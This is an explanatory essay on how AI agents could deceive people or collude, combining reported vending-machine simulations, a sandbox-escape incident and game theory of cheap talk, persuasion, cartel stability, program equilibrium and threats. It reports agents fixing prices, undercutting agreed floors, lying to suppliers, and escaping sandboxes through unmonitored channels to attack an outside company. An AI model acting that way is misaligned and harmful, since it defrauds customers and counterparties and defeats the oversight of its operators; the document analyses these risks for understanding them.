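# How AI systems could deceive people or collude against them: communication, commitment and problem-solving

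## What deception and collusion by AI systems mean, and why cooperative skills are involved

AI systems can act against people's interests by deceiving them or by colluding with one another. This subject mostly concerns AI agents, which take actions over many steps towards a goal and today usually run on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text). An agent might answer customers, order stock, write code or set prices, often alongside agents that work for somebody else. To do this well, it has to communicate persuasively, make promises others can rely on, and work out what others will do. It can also use these skills to mislead people, or to work with other agents at people's expense.

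*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending machines and email one another under human names. As "Charlie Downs", Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, suggested that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. That email only proposed a deal, but in a similar contest run by the testing firm Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 did form a price cartel with rival agents, and bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reported. The customers were simulated, but this is ordinary price fixing, in which sellers agree on a minimum price and buyers pay it.

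### Why sellers would agree, and why agreements break

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) pictures two widget merchants who are unhappy with their thin profits and meet in a tavern to discuss raising prices together. U.S. law has banned such deals for well over a century. Some invented numbers show what tempts the merchants and what stands in their way. Suppose two water machines serve 100 customers a day. Each customer buys one bottle from the cheaper machine, and the customers split evenly if the prices match. A bottle costs the seller $1.00, and each seller can charge either $3.00 or $2.50. Daily profits are then:

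| | B charges $3.00 | B charges $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $3.00** | A $100, B $100 | A $0, B $150 |
| **A charges $2.50** | A $150, B $0 | A $75, B $75 |

A earns more by charging $2.50, whatever B does. It earns $150 instead of $100 if B charges $3.00, and $75 instead of nothing if B charges $2.50. The same is true for B, so both charge $2.50. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Economists call a price above the equilibrium price supracompetitive. If both sellers kept their price at $3.00, they would together earn $50 more a day, all of it from customers, who would pay $300 instead of $250 for the same hundred bottles.

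An agreement alone doesn't change any of these numbers. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, citing a TechCrunch report, says that in a later Andon Labs contest OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors to set a minimum price of $2.15 a drink and then sold at $2.14.

Undercutting can stop being profitable in a repeated game, where players meet the same situation many times and can reward or punish earlier conduct. Suppose A undercuts on Monday, and B responds by charging $2.50 from Tuesday onwards. Compared with staying at $3.00, A gains $50 on Monday and loses $25 on every day after that. The losses cancel the gain by the end of Wednesday, and from Thursday A is worse off. A seller that gives enough weight to later profits will therefore keep the high price out of self-interest. This weight is usually measured by the discount factor, a number between 0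 and 1 for how much a player values the next round's payoff relative to this round's.

A and B don't need to exchange messages in that example, because B only has to watch A's price and A only has to expect B's reaction. This is tacit collusion, which arises when agents watch and respond to each other's actions. In explicit collusion, agents use messages to arrange what they will do. AI agents that set prices do not always collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices approached the monopoly level in some set-ups and settled at the one-round Nash equilibrium in others.

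The distinction is also less firm for AI agents than for people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) point out that two agents' decisions can match because they have a common cause. For instance, two sellers that run on the same model might arrive at the same high price without exchanging messages or observing each other over time.

### What counts as deception

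Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief because that belief serves the deceiver's goal. Dagens reports that in the Andon Labs contest with the broken $2.15 floor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lied to wholesale suppliers about cheaper quotes from their competitors to lower its own costs. But deception does not require a lie. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a used-car seller who makes a car look better than it is, which can be done without words. True statements can also deceive, as when a seller tells a buyer that one rival has raised its price but omits that three others have cut theirs.

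The word "because" excludes mistakes. An agent that misreports its stock by mistake also creates a false belief, but that belief doesn't help the agent achieve its goal, so it would be odd to call the mistake deception.

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent. Ward and colleagues (2023) say it does. Park and colleagues (2024) define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some end other than the truth. Hammond and colleagues give an example from Shearer and colleagues (2023), in which a trading program that learned by trial and error to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions. This is deception by Park and colleagues' definition. To call it deception by Ward and colleagues' definition, someone would first have to establish that the program aimed to create the false belief,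 and not merely to make a profit that happened to depend on it. The definition with "because" falls somewhere between these two. It requires that the behaviour be advantageous because of the false belief, which an investigator can try to establish without settling what the system intends.

The two views also require different measurements, and *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* uses both. A language model first lists the checkable claims in each email, about identity, price, balance, inventory and past actions, and ordinary code compares them with the simulator's log. Separately, another model reads the sender's reasoning text for signs that the sender knowingly misrepresented something. The log check doesn't require judging intent, but it will miss an email that misleads with true statements. Checking the reasoning text could catch such an email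 if the intention appears there.

### Four definitions of collusion

Hammond and colleagues note that collusion has no universal definition. They start from its general usage, secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of one or more others, and widen it for AI to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Parties to classic collusion cooperate despite having a reason to compete, but AI agents may have no such reason because their goals may be compatible from the start. The problem is then that people do not want what the agents are doing together.

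*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter definition from Foxabbott and colleagues (2023). This definition does not require secrecy or intention, because the harm occurs with or without them, but it still requires that the colluders benefit jointly and a victim is harmed. Let U be a player's expected payoff, and let π and π′ be two ways the whole group might behave. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder and U(π′) < U(π) for every victim. It is strongly collusive if both π and π′ are also Nash equilibria.

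The water sellers fit this well if the customers count as a player. Moving from $2.50 to $3.00 raises each seller's profit from $75 to $100 and costs the customers $50, so the move is weakly collusive. It is not strongly collusive in a single round, because either seller would gain by undercutting the other, but it becomes so in the repeated game if the sellers are patient and punish undercutting.

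Rose and colleagues object that nobody can supply the payoffs this definition requires, since it is unclear whether language models have coherent payoffs at all. They add that whether an agent feels better or worse off is irrelevant if it has harmed somebody. Their own definition ignores what the agents gain and has two conditions. The members of a group must have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and they must then take actions that an external party, such as the platform's operator, classes as harmful. Their ideal version adds a third condition, that the harmful action would not have happened without the communication. They drop it for practical use because testing it means rerunning events with messages removed, which is often impossible.

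The objection is weaker where an experiment supplies a score, such as the final balance in a vending contest, but it seems right elsewhere. Under the looser definition, though, agents who exchanged messages and then each did harm for unrelated reasons also count as colluding.

The fourth approach is based on rules. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines collusion as secret collaboration between AI agents that circumvents or violates the rules, protocols or intended objectives of a system designer, and that benefits the colluders at others' expense. Secrecy and benefit also appear in the earlier approaches, but the designer's rule is new. Taken alone, it gives a simple test for collusion, which is whether the agents jointly broke a rule that a human set.

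The choice matters for the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Agents in an OpenAI test were supposed to stay inside sandboxes (closed computing environments). They exploited a flaw in a package manager to build unmonitored channels between themselves, then used the channels to coordinate attacks on outside parties, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rose and colleagues note that the attack left no agent worse off and none obviously better off. The table compares this with a private agreement to sell water at $3.00.

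| Test for collusion | Private agreement on $3.00 water | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Secretive cooperation at others' expense (the general usage in Hammond and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if use of an unmonitored channel is enough for secrecy |
| Joint benefit at a victim's cost (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Yes | Doubtful, for want of a clear gain |
| Communication and harmful action (Rose and colleagues) | Yes, if the external party classes the price as harmful | Yes |
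| Joint breach of a human rule | Only if the designer forbade such agreements | Yes |

The second and fourth tests give almost opposite results. In the later Andon Labs contest, the agents' task was to maximise profit and outperform the competition, and a price agreement might serve that objective very well. A test based only on broken rules could therefore miss the cartel, while one based on gains could miss the attack. It makes sense, then, to define collusion broadly, as cooperation between AI systems that harms a human party or breaks a rule that party set. Under this definition, secrecy affects how hard collusion is to detect, but not whether it occurred.

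The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, part of a course on cooperation between AI systems, says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. Two agents that exchange price information may be running a cartel or filling a joint order. The difference depends on who is harmed and what people have permitted.

### Which people

"A human party" can mean any of three kinds of party. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) observe in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans and will affect other humans too. The first kind is the person or organisation that assigned the task, such as the owner of the vending machine. The second is the counterparty the agent deals with, such as the supplier who heard about the invented quotes, or the owner of a rival machine whose agent believed in the $2.15 floor.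 The third is an outsider who takes no part in the dealings but is affected by them, such as the customer who never saw the sellers' emails, or Hugging Face.

These roles depend on the interaction. A vending customer is an outsider to the sellers' agreement but a counterparty when asking for a refund.

Whether the people running AI agents have reason to stop deception or collusion depends on who it harms. An agent that escapes its sandbox defies the organisation that runs it, so that organisation has every reason to look for the breach and stop it. But a price cartel may enrich the owners of all the agents in it. In that case, however good the owners' monitoring is, they profit from the collusion it would find, so protection for customers has to come from elsewhere.

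### Why the skills of cooperation come into it

In the fifth section of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two ways that cooperative skill can lead to harm. First, cooperation can itself be harmful, because those who cooperate may gain at the expense of those they leave out. Collusion is a harm of this kind, and it doesn't require misusing any skill. The sellers who agree on $3.00, for example, are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Second, agents that learn to cooperate also acquire the means to deceive and coerce.

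The argument for this second danger starts with communication. Where interests partly conflict, a message helps only if the other side believes it, so an agent that learns to cooperate by message must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones. A deceiver needs the same abilities. Commitment carries a similar risk, since whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible. An agent must also understand what others want and believe to find a deal that suits them, and that understanding can reveal their weaknesses.

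The Cooperative AI Foundation adds punishment to the list. Social norms collapse if nobody can punish those who break them, but the power to punish is also useful for extortion. The same kind of conditional punishment that might keep fishers from emptying a shared lake also keeps the water sellers' price at $3.00, because B is ready to cut its price if A cheats.

AI agents could use persuasive communication to propose and agree on a joint plan, and also to deceive a person who stands in the way. Credible commitments could keep them to the plan when each could gain by leaving it, and make their threats against anyone who resists more believable. They could use strategic problem-solving, which includes the understanding of others that Dafoe and colleagues discuss, to find the plan and the gap in a rule or weakness in a counterpart that makes it work.

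Dafoe and colleagues argue from what the skills consist of, and they support the argument with examples rather than experiments. The argument makes a good case that one ability *can* serve both ends, but it does not establish how far training for honest cooperation would in practice produce a capable deceiver, or whether an agent able to deceive would do so. They also think some advances help one of these ends more than the other. They suggest that reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations may favour honest disclosure over deception, and that contracts binding all parties may favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. They also hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm.

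## Theory: how communication can mislead people and help AI systems coordinate

Since the 1980s economists have studied how much a listener can learn from a speaker who wants something different. Much of this work concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be verified by the listener. The emails between vending agents are cheap talk. Later work asks how much a speaker can influence a listener using only true statements. The examples involve people and firms, but the reasoning depends only on what each side wants and knows, so it applies to an AI system to the extent that the system pursues a goal consistently.

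### How much cheap talk can convey

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows that listeners can sometimes have good reason to believe self-interested speakers, even when those speakers can say anything without penalty. In its example, a company, Rayco, must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks both are equally likely. Rayco gains 1 if it places a high-ability Sally correctly, 3 if it places a low-ability Sally correctly, and nothing if it makes a mistake.

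If Sally wants the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco earns 2 on average by believing her. It would earn 1.5 if it ignored her and always gave her the undemanding job. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

In most real cases, the speaker's interests partly differ from the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium such a speaker in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. An invented example shows why. A supplier's AI agent knows the quality of a batch of goods on a scale from 0 to 100. The buyer thinks every value equally likely and wants an accurate estimate. The agent wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points above the true value, and dislikes overshooting that target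 as much as undershooting it by the same amount.

Exact reports fail here. If the buyer takes claims at face value, the agent adds 10 points. If the buyer then subtracts 10, the agent adds 20, and so on. But two grades can work. The agent reports "low" for quality below 30 and "high" otherwise, so the buyer estimates 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". An agent with goods of quality 20 would like an estimate of 30. It truthfully reports "low", because lying would raise the estimate to 65, which is further from 30 than 15 is. At quality 30 the agent wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, and at higher qualities it prefers "high".

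If the agent wants the estimate to be b points too high, the boundary between two grades falls at 50 − 2b. A bias of 5 points allows a third grade, but at 25 points the boundary reaches zero and the agent can convey nothing. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that talk is no more informative than babble when one side's gain is the other's loss.

Knowing that the agent wants 10 extra points protects the buyer. A buyer who wrongly thought the agent was impartial would accept its exact figures and overestimate every batch by 10 points.

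### Persuasion with true statements

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a speaker who cannot lie but controls what the listener learns. ("Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.) In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome.

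His best investigation always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and also returns it for 3 in 7 of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, that gives 30 correct "guilty" results and 30 wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the judge's belief after such a result is

P(guilty | "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

At a 50% probability of guilt, the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

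| Investigation, per 100 defendants | Convictions | Innocent people among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The design works because the judge already acquits at 30%, so the prosecutor loses nothing when the judge's belief in guilt falls to zero in 40 cases. This allows him to raise it to 50% in the other 60. If he let any more innocent people test "guilty", her belief after that result would fall below 50% and she would acquit everyone. As the last column of the table shows, the judge decides no better than she would without an investigation, so all the gain goes to the prosecutor.

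A more cautious judge reduces this gain but does not eliminate it. If she convicts only when she believes the probability of guilt is at least p, with p above 30%, the prosecutor can win convictions in 0.3/p of cases, which is 40% for p = 75% and about 33% for p = 90%. In a related model, Robertson finds that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

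An AI adviser could apply the same method to customers. Suppose an insurance policy suits 30 out of 100 customers, and customers buy it if they think it is at least 50% likely to suit them. The adviser runs a comparison that the policy passes for all 30 of those customers and for 30 of the other 70, perhaps because the comparison counts the monthly price but omits the exclusions. The adviser reports each result truthfully. Sixty customers buy the policy, and it doesn't suit half of them.

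This analogy assumes that the adviser fixes its method in advance and the customer knows it. Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic when, for example, a school adopts a coarse grading policy or researchers register a drug trial before it starts. An AI system that applies one selection rule to every customer is committed in a similar way, but its customers seldom know the rule, and the operator might override it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models such overrides with a central bank whose report sometimes follows the official method and sometimes carries whatever message the country's leader chooses.

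The adviser might instead look at all the facts and then choose which to mention. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this situation, in which a speaker may withhold information but not lie, to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A good defence for the customer is to treat silence as bad news. If the adviser certainly knows the exclusions but doesn't mention them, they are probably unfavourable. This defence is weaker if the customer can't tell whether the adviser has the information. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, observes that partial disclosure can then be the only equilibrium.

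Sobel defines a message as deceptive, roughly, if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent. Partial disclosure therefore counts as deception when full disclosure was possible. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and it need not deceive. If every seller calls its product the best and every buyer discounts the claim, the sellers lie without deceiving anyone.

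Selecting facts well also requires knowing what the listener already believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used the best design, half of those convicted were guilty, so the share of guilty defendants could be as low as 20%. An AI adviser with sales records from many customers would have similar data to learn from.

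### When a listener can be fooled

The listener in these models is fully rational, which Little (2023) describes as understanding the speaker's strategy and updating by Bayes' rule. No speaker can shift such a listener's beliefs in one direction on average. The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 50% in 60 cases and zero in 40, which averages to her initial belief of 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%). She can still be wrong about an individual defendant. Whenever she convicts an innocent person, the investigation has raised her belief in that person's guilt from 30% to 50%.

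Deception can therefore push beliefs the same way in case after case only if the listener misunderstands the speaker. The buyer who thinks the supplier's agent is impartial misjudges its aims. A customer can also know that the insurance adviser wants a sale but misjudge its strategy, because she thinks its comparison is thorough. She would then feel certain after a pass, when she should be only 50% confident. With customers like her, the adviser could loosen the comparison until the policy passes for everybody, and make 100 sales instead of 60.

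When a listener cannot check a claim, a misjudgement about it can last, because nothing that happens afterwards corrects it. But being unable to check does not by itself bias a rational listener, who gives the claim less weight, as in cheap talk.

People who deal with AI systems probably meet all of these conditions at times, some more often than others. They can guess the aims of a shop's own assistant more easily than those of a general-purpose assistant, because a business that deploys a general-purpose assistant can give it instructions its users never see. An assistant's strategy is usually even harder to work out. Few users could explain how it picks three facts out of thirty, and its developers may not be able to either. Some claims are also easier to check than others. A customer can look up a rival's price in a minute but may not learn for years that an insurance policy excludes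 her illness.

People are also more trusting than the models assume. In *Why Lying Pays*, Kawagoe and Takizawa (2005) ran a laboratory game in which one type of sender had a reason to misrepresent herself and mostly did, yet receivers tended to believe the messages. The senders were not AI systems, so persuasion trials with AI are needed to show how far this trust extends to a machine. Still, the result suggests that the rational listener's immunity is a poor guide to what an AI adviser could achieve. A more practical objection came up in a discussion on the forum LessWrong of *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post that links the model to persuasive AI: applying the model requires listing every possible state of the world, which is rarely feasible outside a simple case like the trial.

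### How messages select an equilibrium

AI systems can also settle on a joint plan by talking. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among three equally good restaurants. Meeting at any of them is a Nash equilibrium, so the hard part is picking the same one. Susan solves this by telling Roberto where she is going.

Her message is believable for two reasons. She wants Roberto to believe it only if it is true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signalling. And once she thinks he believes it, it is in her interest to go there, which they call self-committing.

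Sellers who meet repeatedly face a similar choice. Suppose the two water sellers can charge any price from $2.50 to $3.00. As long as they are patient and punish undercutting, each of these prices is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If they can only watch each other's prices, they may take a long time to settle on one, or never rise above $2.50. A single message proposing a price can solve this problem, which is a large part of why cartels talk despite the risk of leaving evidence. Claude Opus 4.6's email proposing prices served the same purpose. Pricing programs that only post prices can't send such a message, but agents built on language models can, because they share a language.

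Talk cannot create an equilibrium where none exists, so a promise to charge $3.00 would be worthless if the sellers met only once.

A problem that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann remains even in the repeated game. Two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for rabbits gets 7 if the other does too and 8 if the other hunts stag, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also like the other to believe it. An invitation to collude has the same problem. Seller A wants B to charge $3.00 even if A intends to charge $2.50 and take all of the day's customers. Such an invitation can go wrong for those who accept it, as when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 floor and then undercut it by a cent.

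Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but still expect talk to help. They cite experiments on collusion and the fact that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices. They add that an invitation to collude becomes self-signalling if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheat worse off than if nobody had colluded.

Sellers may also disagree about which equilibrium to choose. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Talk helps them coordinate, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Two AI bidding agents dividing up contracts of unequal value would have the same problem. More talk can limit the losses. Farrell and Rabin report Rabin's (1994) result that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite equilibrium.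 Extra rounds take AI agents little effort, which may make this kind of bargaining easier for them than for human managers who must meet in secret.

### Who can ignore the message

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at cheap talk plausibly favours cooperation over coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. This is largely right for the listener. Sobel similarly points out that deception is impossible if the listener pays no attention. The judge, for example, could ignore the prosecutor's investigation and still decide correctly in 70 cases out of 100. But a listener must first notice that the channel is harmful, and ignoring it also means losing any honest information it carries. Rayco, for instance, would lose half a point on average by ignoring an honest Sally.

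The argument does not extend to people outside the conversation. When two sellers' agents agree by email to charge $3.00 for water, the customer has no message to ignore, and the agents profit from heeding the messages they receive. Someone who monitors the emails might discover the agreement. But while a buyer who learns of a supplier's bias can correct her estimate at once, a customer who learns of the cartel still pays $3.00 unless she can buy elsewhere or someone breaks up the cartel.

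## Theory: how commitment makes collusion stable and threats believable

A cartel lasts only if its members resist the temptation to undercut one another, so they need credible commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. In a repeated game, the cost of backing out can be the loss of later profits.

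### How patient the members must be

Suppose n sellers have the same costs and offer the same product, and customers always buy from the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, which is the price a single seller would choose, they earn a total profit of M per round, or M/n each. A seller that undercuts this price by a cent wins every customer and earns almost M in that round. The others then cut their prices to cost permanently, so nobody makes a profit afterwards.

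If δ is the discount factor, a seller that keeps to the agreement earns

M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ).

Cheating earns M once. Keeping to the agreement is at least as good if

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers therefore need a discount factor of at least 0.5, and five need 0.8. Larger cartels are harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to lose, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

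The punishment needs no outside enforcement. Once every rival sells at cost, a seller that charges more loses its customers and one that charges less loses money, so it may as well sell at cost too.

Collusion requires more patience when the punishment is milder. The two water sellers earn $100 a day each at $3.00, and one that undercuts earns $150. If they could punish undercutting by selling at cost, they would need a discount factor of only 1/3. But if the price never falls below $2.50, each still earns $75 a day during the punishment, and they need a discount factor of 2/3.

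Slow detection also makes collusion harder. If a cheat can collect the whole market's profit for L rounds before the others respond, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Number of sellers | Lowest discount factor if rivals respond after 1 round | If rivals respond after 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

More frequent interaction helps a cartel because the next round arrives sooner, so sellers discount it less. Suppose a seller values a dollar of profit a year from now at 40 cents, perhaps because it may have closed by then. If rivals take a year to respond to a price cut, the discount factor per round is 0.4, and even two sellers can't sustain the monopoly price. If rivals respond within a month, the discount factor is about 0.93, and up to 13 sellers can sustain that price. If they respond within a day, nearly 400 sellers can.

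Both cases depend on how quickly sellers respond to a rival's price cut. Pricing software can check rivals' posted prices every few minutes and change its own immediately. This speed doesn't help if the price cut is hidden, as with a private discount. A seller that sees only its own sales might also mistake a slow day for cheating and start a price war.

The condition assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If everyone knows that a contest ends on day 365, nobody can punish cheating on that day, so everyone cheats. Since everyone will cheat on day 365 anyway, that threat can't deter cheating on day 364, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An AI agent that knows when a test ends could therefore behave more competitively in the test than in an open-ended deployment.

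### Programs that read each other

Software might also make collusion stable without repetition. Suppose the water sellers compete for only one day. They face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Here cooperating means charging $3.00 and defecting means charging $2.50. Suppose each owner submits a program instead of a price, and each program reads the other's source code before it sets a price. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

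*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for the simplest program that cooperates in this setting. In the water market, CliqueBot would charge $3.00 if the other program's code is identical to its own, and $2.50 otherwise. If both owners submit it, both programs charge $3.00 and each seller earns $100. If B's owner submits any other program, A's program charges $2.50, so B can earn at most $75. Neither owner gains by switching, so the price stays at $3.00 even though there are no later rounds.

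The promise is credible because the code carries it out. A human seller could promise to charge $3.00 and change her mind after hearing her rival promise the same, but CliqueBot's code has no step for reconsidering. Two programs that always charge $2.50 are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes collusion possible but not certain. According to *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), program equilibria can in general support the same outcomes as a repeated game, namely those that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

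CliqueBot is fragile. If one owner renames a variable or adds a comment, the codes no longer match and both sellers charge $2.50. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to draw up the list beforehand. For rival firms, agreeing on the exact code would be explicit collusion and would leave evidence. Firms that license the same pricing software might have matching code without any agreement. (Whether an AI system would cooperate with copies of itself just because they reason alike is a separate question.)

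### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use a proof instead of comparing code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the other program's code, that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never charges $3.00 while its rival charges $2.50. FairBot can also cooperate with a program written in a different programming language.

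It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, whose behaviour depends on a proof about the first, and so on. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a similar puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and around 95% guessed that the program would fail to find a proof and would defect.

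In fact both programs cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the theorem says that it can also prove the statement itself. For the water sellers, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Let S be the sentence "If the programs can prove S, both will charge $3.00."
2. Suppose the programs can prove S. They can then also prove that S is provable, and together these two results prove that both will charge $3.00.
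3. Each program charges $3.00 once it has a proof that the other will. So if the programs can prove S, both will charge $3.00. That is exactly what S claims, so S is true.
4. The first three steps amount to a proof of S. The programs can find it, and so both charge $3.00.

Barasz and colleagues set no limit on the length of a proof. Critch and colleagues show that the result also holds for programs that stop searching at a fixed length, if the limit is high enough. The time needed to check every possible text grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but the programs could finish in a fraction of a second by trying a known proof first.

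Small changes to the rule can reverse the outcome. Critch and colleagues show, by the same kind of argument, that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. They left open what happens when such a program meets a length-limited FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves for one concrete proof system that FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Someone who read the code of two pricing programs could therefore easily misjudge whether they would collude.

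A program can also run the other program to see what it does, instead of using proofs. Two programs that simulate each other would never finish, so *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. Eventually, one of the nested simulations cooperates outright and the chain ends. A rival that always charges $2.50 against this program earns 75 + 75ε dollars on average, which is less than $100 if ε is below 1/3. The method is easy to program and works even when nobody can interpret the opponent's code.

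### What is missing in practice

Nobody can yet apply FairBot's method to AI agents built on neural networks. A language model's behaviour results from billions of numerical weights, and no known method can prove from those weights what price the model will charge. Duclaux and colleagues point to the gap between their toy programs and large language models. Simulation needs no proof, but it requires a copy of the rival's model and instructions, which the rival would rarely hand over.

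The sellers must also verify that the code they read is the code that runs. B's owner could show A a copy of CliqueBot and then run a program that always charges $2.50. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if the players don't randomise, the only stable outcomes are then the Nash equilibria of the ordinary one-round game. For the water sellers, that means charging $2.50. Testing a rival's program on sample cases doesn't solve this, because the program could behave differently in other cases.

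Some technologies narrow this gap. Dafoe and colleagues mention trusted hardware and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. On the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger, smart contracts can read one another's code, and the public code is the code that runs. But a smart contract controls only what is on the ledger. It could hold a seller's deposit, but someone would have to enter the price the vending machine charged.

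Agents may not need complete access to each other, either. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled a Prisoner's Dilemma between eight simple programs that received only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity that this information removed. They also varied the programs' caution, meaning how likely it had to be, before a program cooperated, that its opponent was one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were known.

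With a caution level of 80% and information about the opponent's behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and in simulations where more successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating. When the caution level was 50%, 14% transparency was enough for cooperation. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

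These thresholds shouldn't be applied to language models, because they depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not through a single threshold. The more useful finding is that partial knowledge of an opponent can be enough for collusion when it reveals something about how the opponent will act.

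### Threats against people

An AI agent could also use commitment to make its threats believable to a person who stands in its way. A threat works if its target believes that the other side will carry it out, a point that the economist Thomas Schelling developed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Threats are often hard to believe, because carrying one out after the target has refused usually leaves the threatener worse off.

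The target must also believe that giving in will help. Suppose an AI agent has locked a firm's files, which are worth $10,000 to the firm, and demands $4,000 to release them. Let p be the probability that the firm loses the files if it refuses, and q the probability that it loses them even if it pays. Paying is better if

4,000 + 10,000q < 10,000p, or p − q > 0.4.

If the firm puts p at 90% and q at 60%, it should refuse. If the agent credibly commits to releasing the files, lowering q to 10%, the firm should pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such a commitment would make ransomware more effective. Victims who paid would recover their files more often, but extortion would also become more profitable.

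An extortionist can make a threat more credible by handing it to an automatic system, because the target can no longer hope that a human will relent. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a retaliatory nuclear launch even if its leaders were incapacitated. The ability to launch without them made retaliation credible, but it would also have made a mistaken launch hard to stop.

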